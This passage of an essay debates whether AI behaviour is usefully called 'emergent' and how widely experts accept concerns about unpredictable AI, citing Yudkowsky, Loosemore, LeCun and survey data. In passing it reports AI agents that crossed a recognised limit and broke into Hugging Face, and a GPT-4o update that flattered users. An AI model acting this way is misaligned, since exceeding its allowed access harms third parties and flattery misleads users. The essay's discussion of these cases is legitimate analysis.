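The objection is weaker against anyone who defines emergence precisely and keeps to that definition. Bedau's weak emergence passes the deletion test. Calling the fate of a pattern in the Game of Life weakly emergent implies that no formula can predict it, so finding one would refute the claim. However, researchers can seldom support such a claim about AI.

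### Emergence as a warning

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay took "emergent" to mean that people know a system's rules but not how those rules produce what they see. The word can still be useful in this sense, just as a "fragile" label helps a carrier handle a box without explaining why the contents might break. Someone who calls an AI system's behaviour emergent may be warning developers to test the whole system, since tests of its parts could miss something.

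The case for studying AI before deployment needs the word "emergent" only as a warning. Even if the word explains nothing about OpenAI's agents, it is useful if it leads developers to test the agents together as well as one at a time. The criticism in Yudkowsky's essay hardly applies to this use of the word.

The warning still needs evidence, because developers would soon ignore it if people called every AI product emergent, just as a carrier soon ignores "fragile" labels when every box has one. Yudkowsky's complaint would also apply fully to a developer who tested a system, called the result emergent and never looked for its cause.

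AI safety researchers have continued this argument about method in a friendlier tone. In the online dialogue *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, one participant described a common mistake in which researchers hold a system's surroundings fixed to make a problem manageable, forget they have done so, and then conclude that everything important happens inside the system. Anyone who had tested OpenAI's agents only in isolation could have made this mistake.

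Others in *Complex systems research as a field* doubted the field's methods, but they had looked into it and had reasons for their doubts. One had tried a textbook on complex systems and found plenty of mathematics but no clear account of its purpose, though a podcast later made a better case for the field.

### Rejecting complexity and rejecting danger

People who reject the complexity argument often fear AI, and some who accept it do not. Yudkowsky saw little value in complexity theory, but became one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone. Landgrebe and Smith, by contrast, argue from the complexity of the brain that people need not fear AI at all.

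Loosemore himself came to reject some of the most prominent warnings, in which a superintelligent AI follows an instruction to a disastrous conclusion that its makers plainly did not want. He called these scenarios "logically incoherent at a fundamental level" because he thought an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers had meant. He also suggested that a different kind of motivation system might make an AI extremely stable and safe. This need not contradict his earlier view that absolute guarantees are impossible, since a system can be reliable even if nobody can prove it.

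But understanding what people want does not ensure that a system will do it. The case of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shows that an AI can recognise a limit and still cross it. Those agents were not superintelligent, so their case does not refute everything Loosemore said.

Some well-known people have called fears of AI unfounded for reasons that have little to do with complexity. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked abilities that even a cat has, such as planning and understanding the physical world. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and has no wants.

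LeCun and Andreessen were discussing threats to humanity as a whole, and their reasons do not carry over to smaller failures. An AI system does not need to be alive or understand physics as well as a cat to flatter users, as the GPT-4o update did, or to break into Hugging Face, as AI agents did. Someone could agree with both men about extinction and still want developers to study whole systems before release.

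Officials may also set a concern aside without calling it unfounded. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He added that this did not mean abandoning all safety concerns, but that governments should focus on the opportunities. This argument about priorities is closer to rejecting step 5, the claim that learning about harmful behaviour is worth the delay, than to denying that AI can behave unpredictably.

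Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a more detailed argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to adapt, and they recommend making institutions more resilient instead of planning around superintelligence. Like Wildavsky, they put more trust in recovering from errors than in predicting them. If they are right, developers have less reason to delay a release but may still have to test for faults that spread quickly.

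### How widely people accept the concern now

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About seven in ten thought it likely that the AI systems of 2043 would often behave in ways that surprise people. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Even so, these figures hardly support the claim that the field regards such concerns as baseless.

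One AI safety textbook also includes an exercise for students on the idea behind Gall's rule, which is that engineers can build large, working systems by scaling up small ones.

Another exercise concerns a tax on bachelors in Argentina around 1900. Men were exempt if they could prove that a woman had refused to marry them, so some paid women to refuse. This unplanned trade arose as people adapted to the rule, much as OpenAI's agents adapted to the obstacles in their test.

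The government-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats how to forecast new abilities as an open scientific question. Companies have also begun to act on the concern. OpenAI now searches simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, which suggests it does not believe it can already predict everything its models do.

This is acceptance of the concern, but not necessarily of the complexity argument. A researcher may expect AI to surprise people because the tools for inspecting networks are still poor, and believe better tools will solve the problem. The International AI Safety Report likewise does not claim that the behaviour of AI systems is irreducible. Few people have adopted Loosemore's stronger claim that complexity makes the usual ways of designing AI fail, and the success of trained networks is a good reason not to.

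The complaint that these concerns are dismissed is therefore mostly out of date. Some prominent people still reject warnings of catastrophe, some of them scornfully, but governments, companies and many researchers accept that AI systems can behave in ways their makers did not foresee. More often in the record of 2025 and 2026, people accepted the general concern but missed or overrode a particular warning. The release of the GPT-4o update and the attack on Hugging Face both came after OpenAI's testers or staff had seen signs of trouble.

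### What a dismissal is evidence of

People who feel ignored are usually mistaken when they treat hostility as a sign that they are right. Suppose that 10 out of 100 unorthodox arguments are sound, and that experts dismiss 6 of those 10 and 81 of the 90 unsound ones. Of the 87 arguments they dismiss, only 6 are sound, or about 7 per cent. Dismissal has lowered the chance that an argument is sound from 10 per cent to about 7, even though these experts wrongly dismiss most of the sound ones. It would raise the chance only if experts dismissed a larger share of sound arguments than of unsound ones.

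When experts dismiss a concern, their reasons are usually better evidence than the dismissal itself. An insult without an argument adds almost nothing either way, so Yudkowsky's rudeness does not show that Loosemore is right about complexity or that Yudkowsky is wrong about the word "emergence".

Loosemore compared his position to that of Copernicus, whose theory that the Earth goes round the Sun met resistance from other astronomers. But according to the astronomy textbook he quoted, the observations of the time fitted Copernicus's theory and Ptolemy's equally well, and Copernicus's needed at least as many circles. Astronomers therefore had reason to doubt him until later observations settled the matter. Evidence from trained networks has begun to test Loosemore's claims in a similar way, with mixed results so far.
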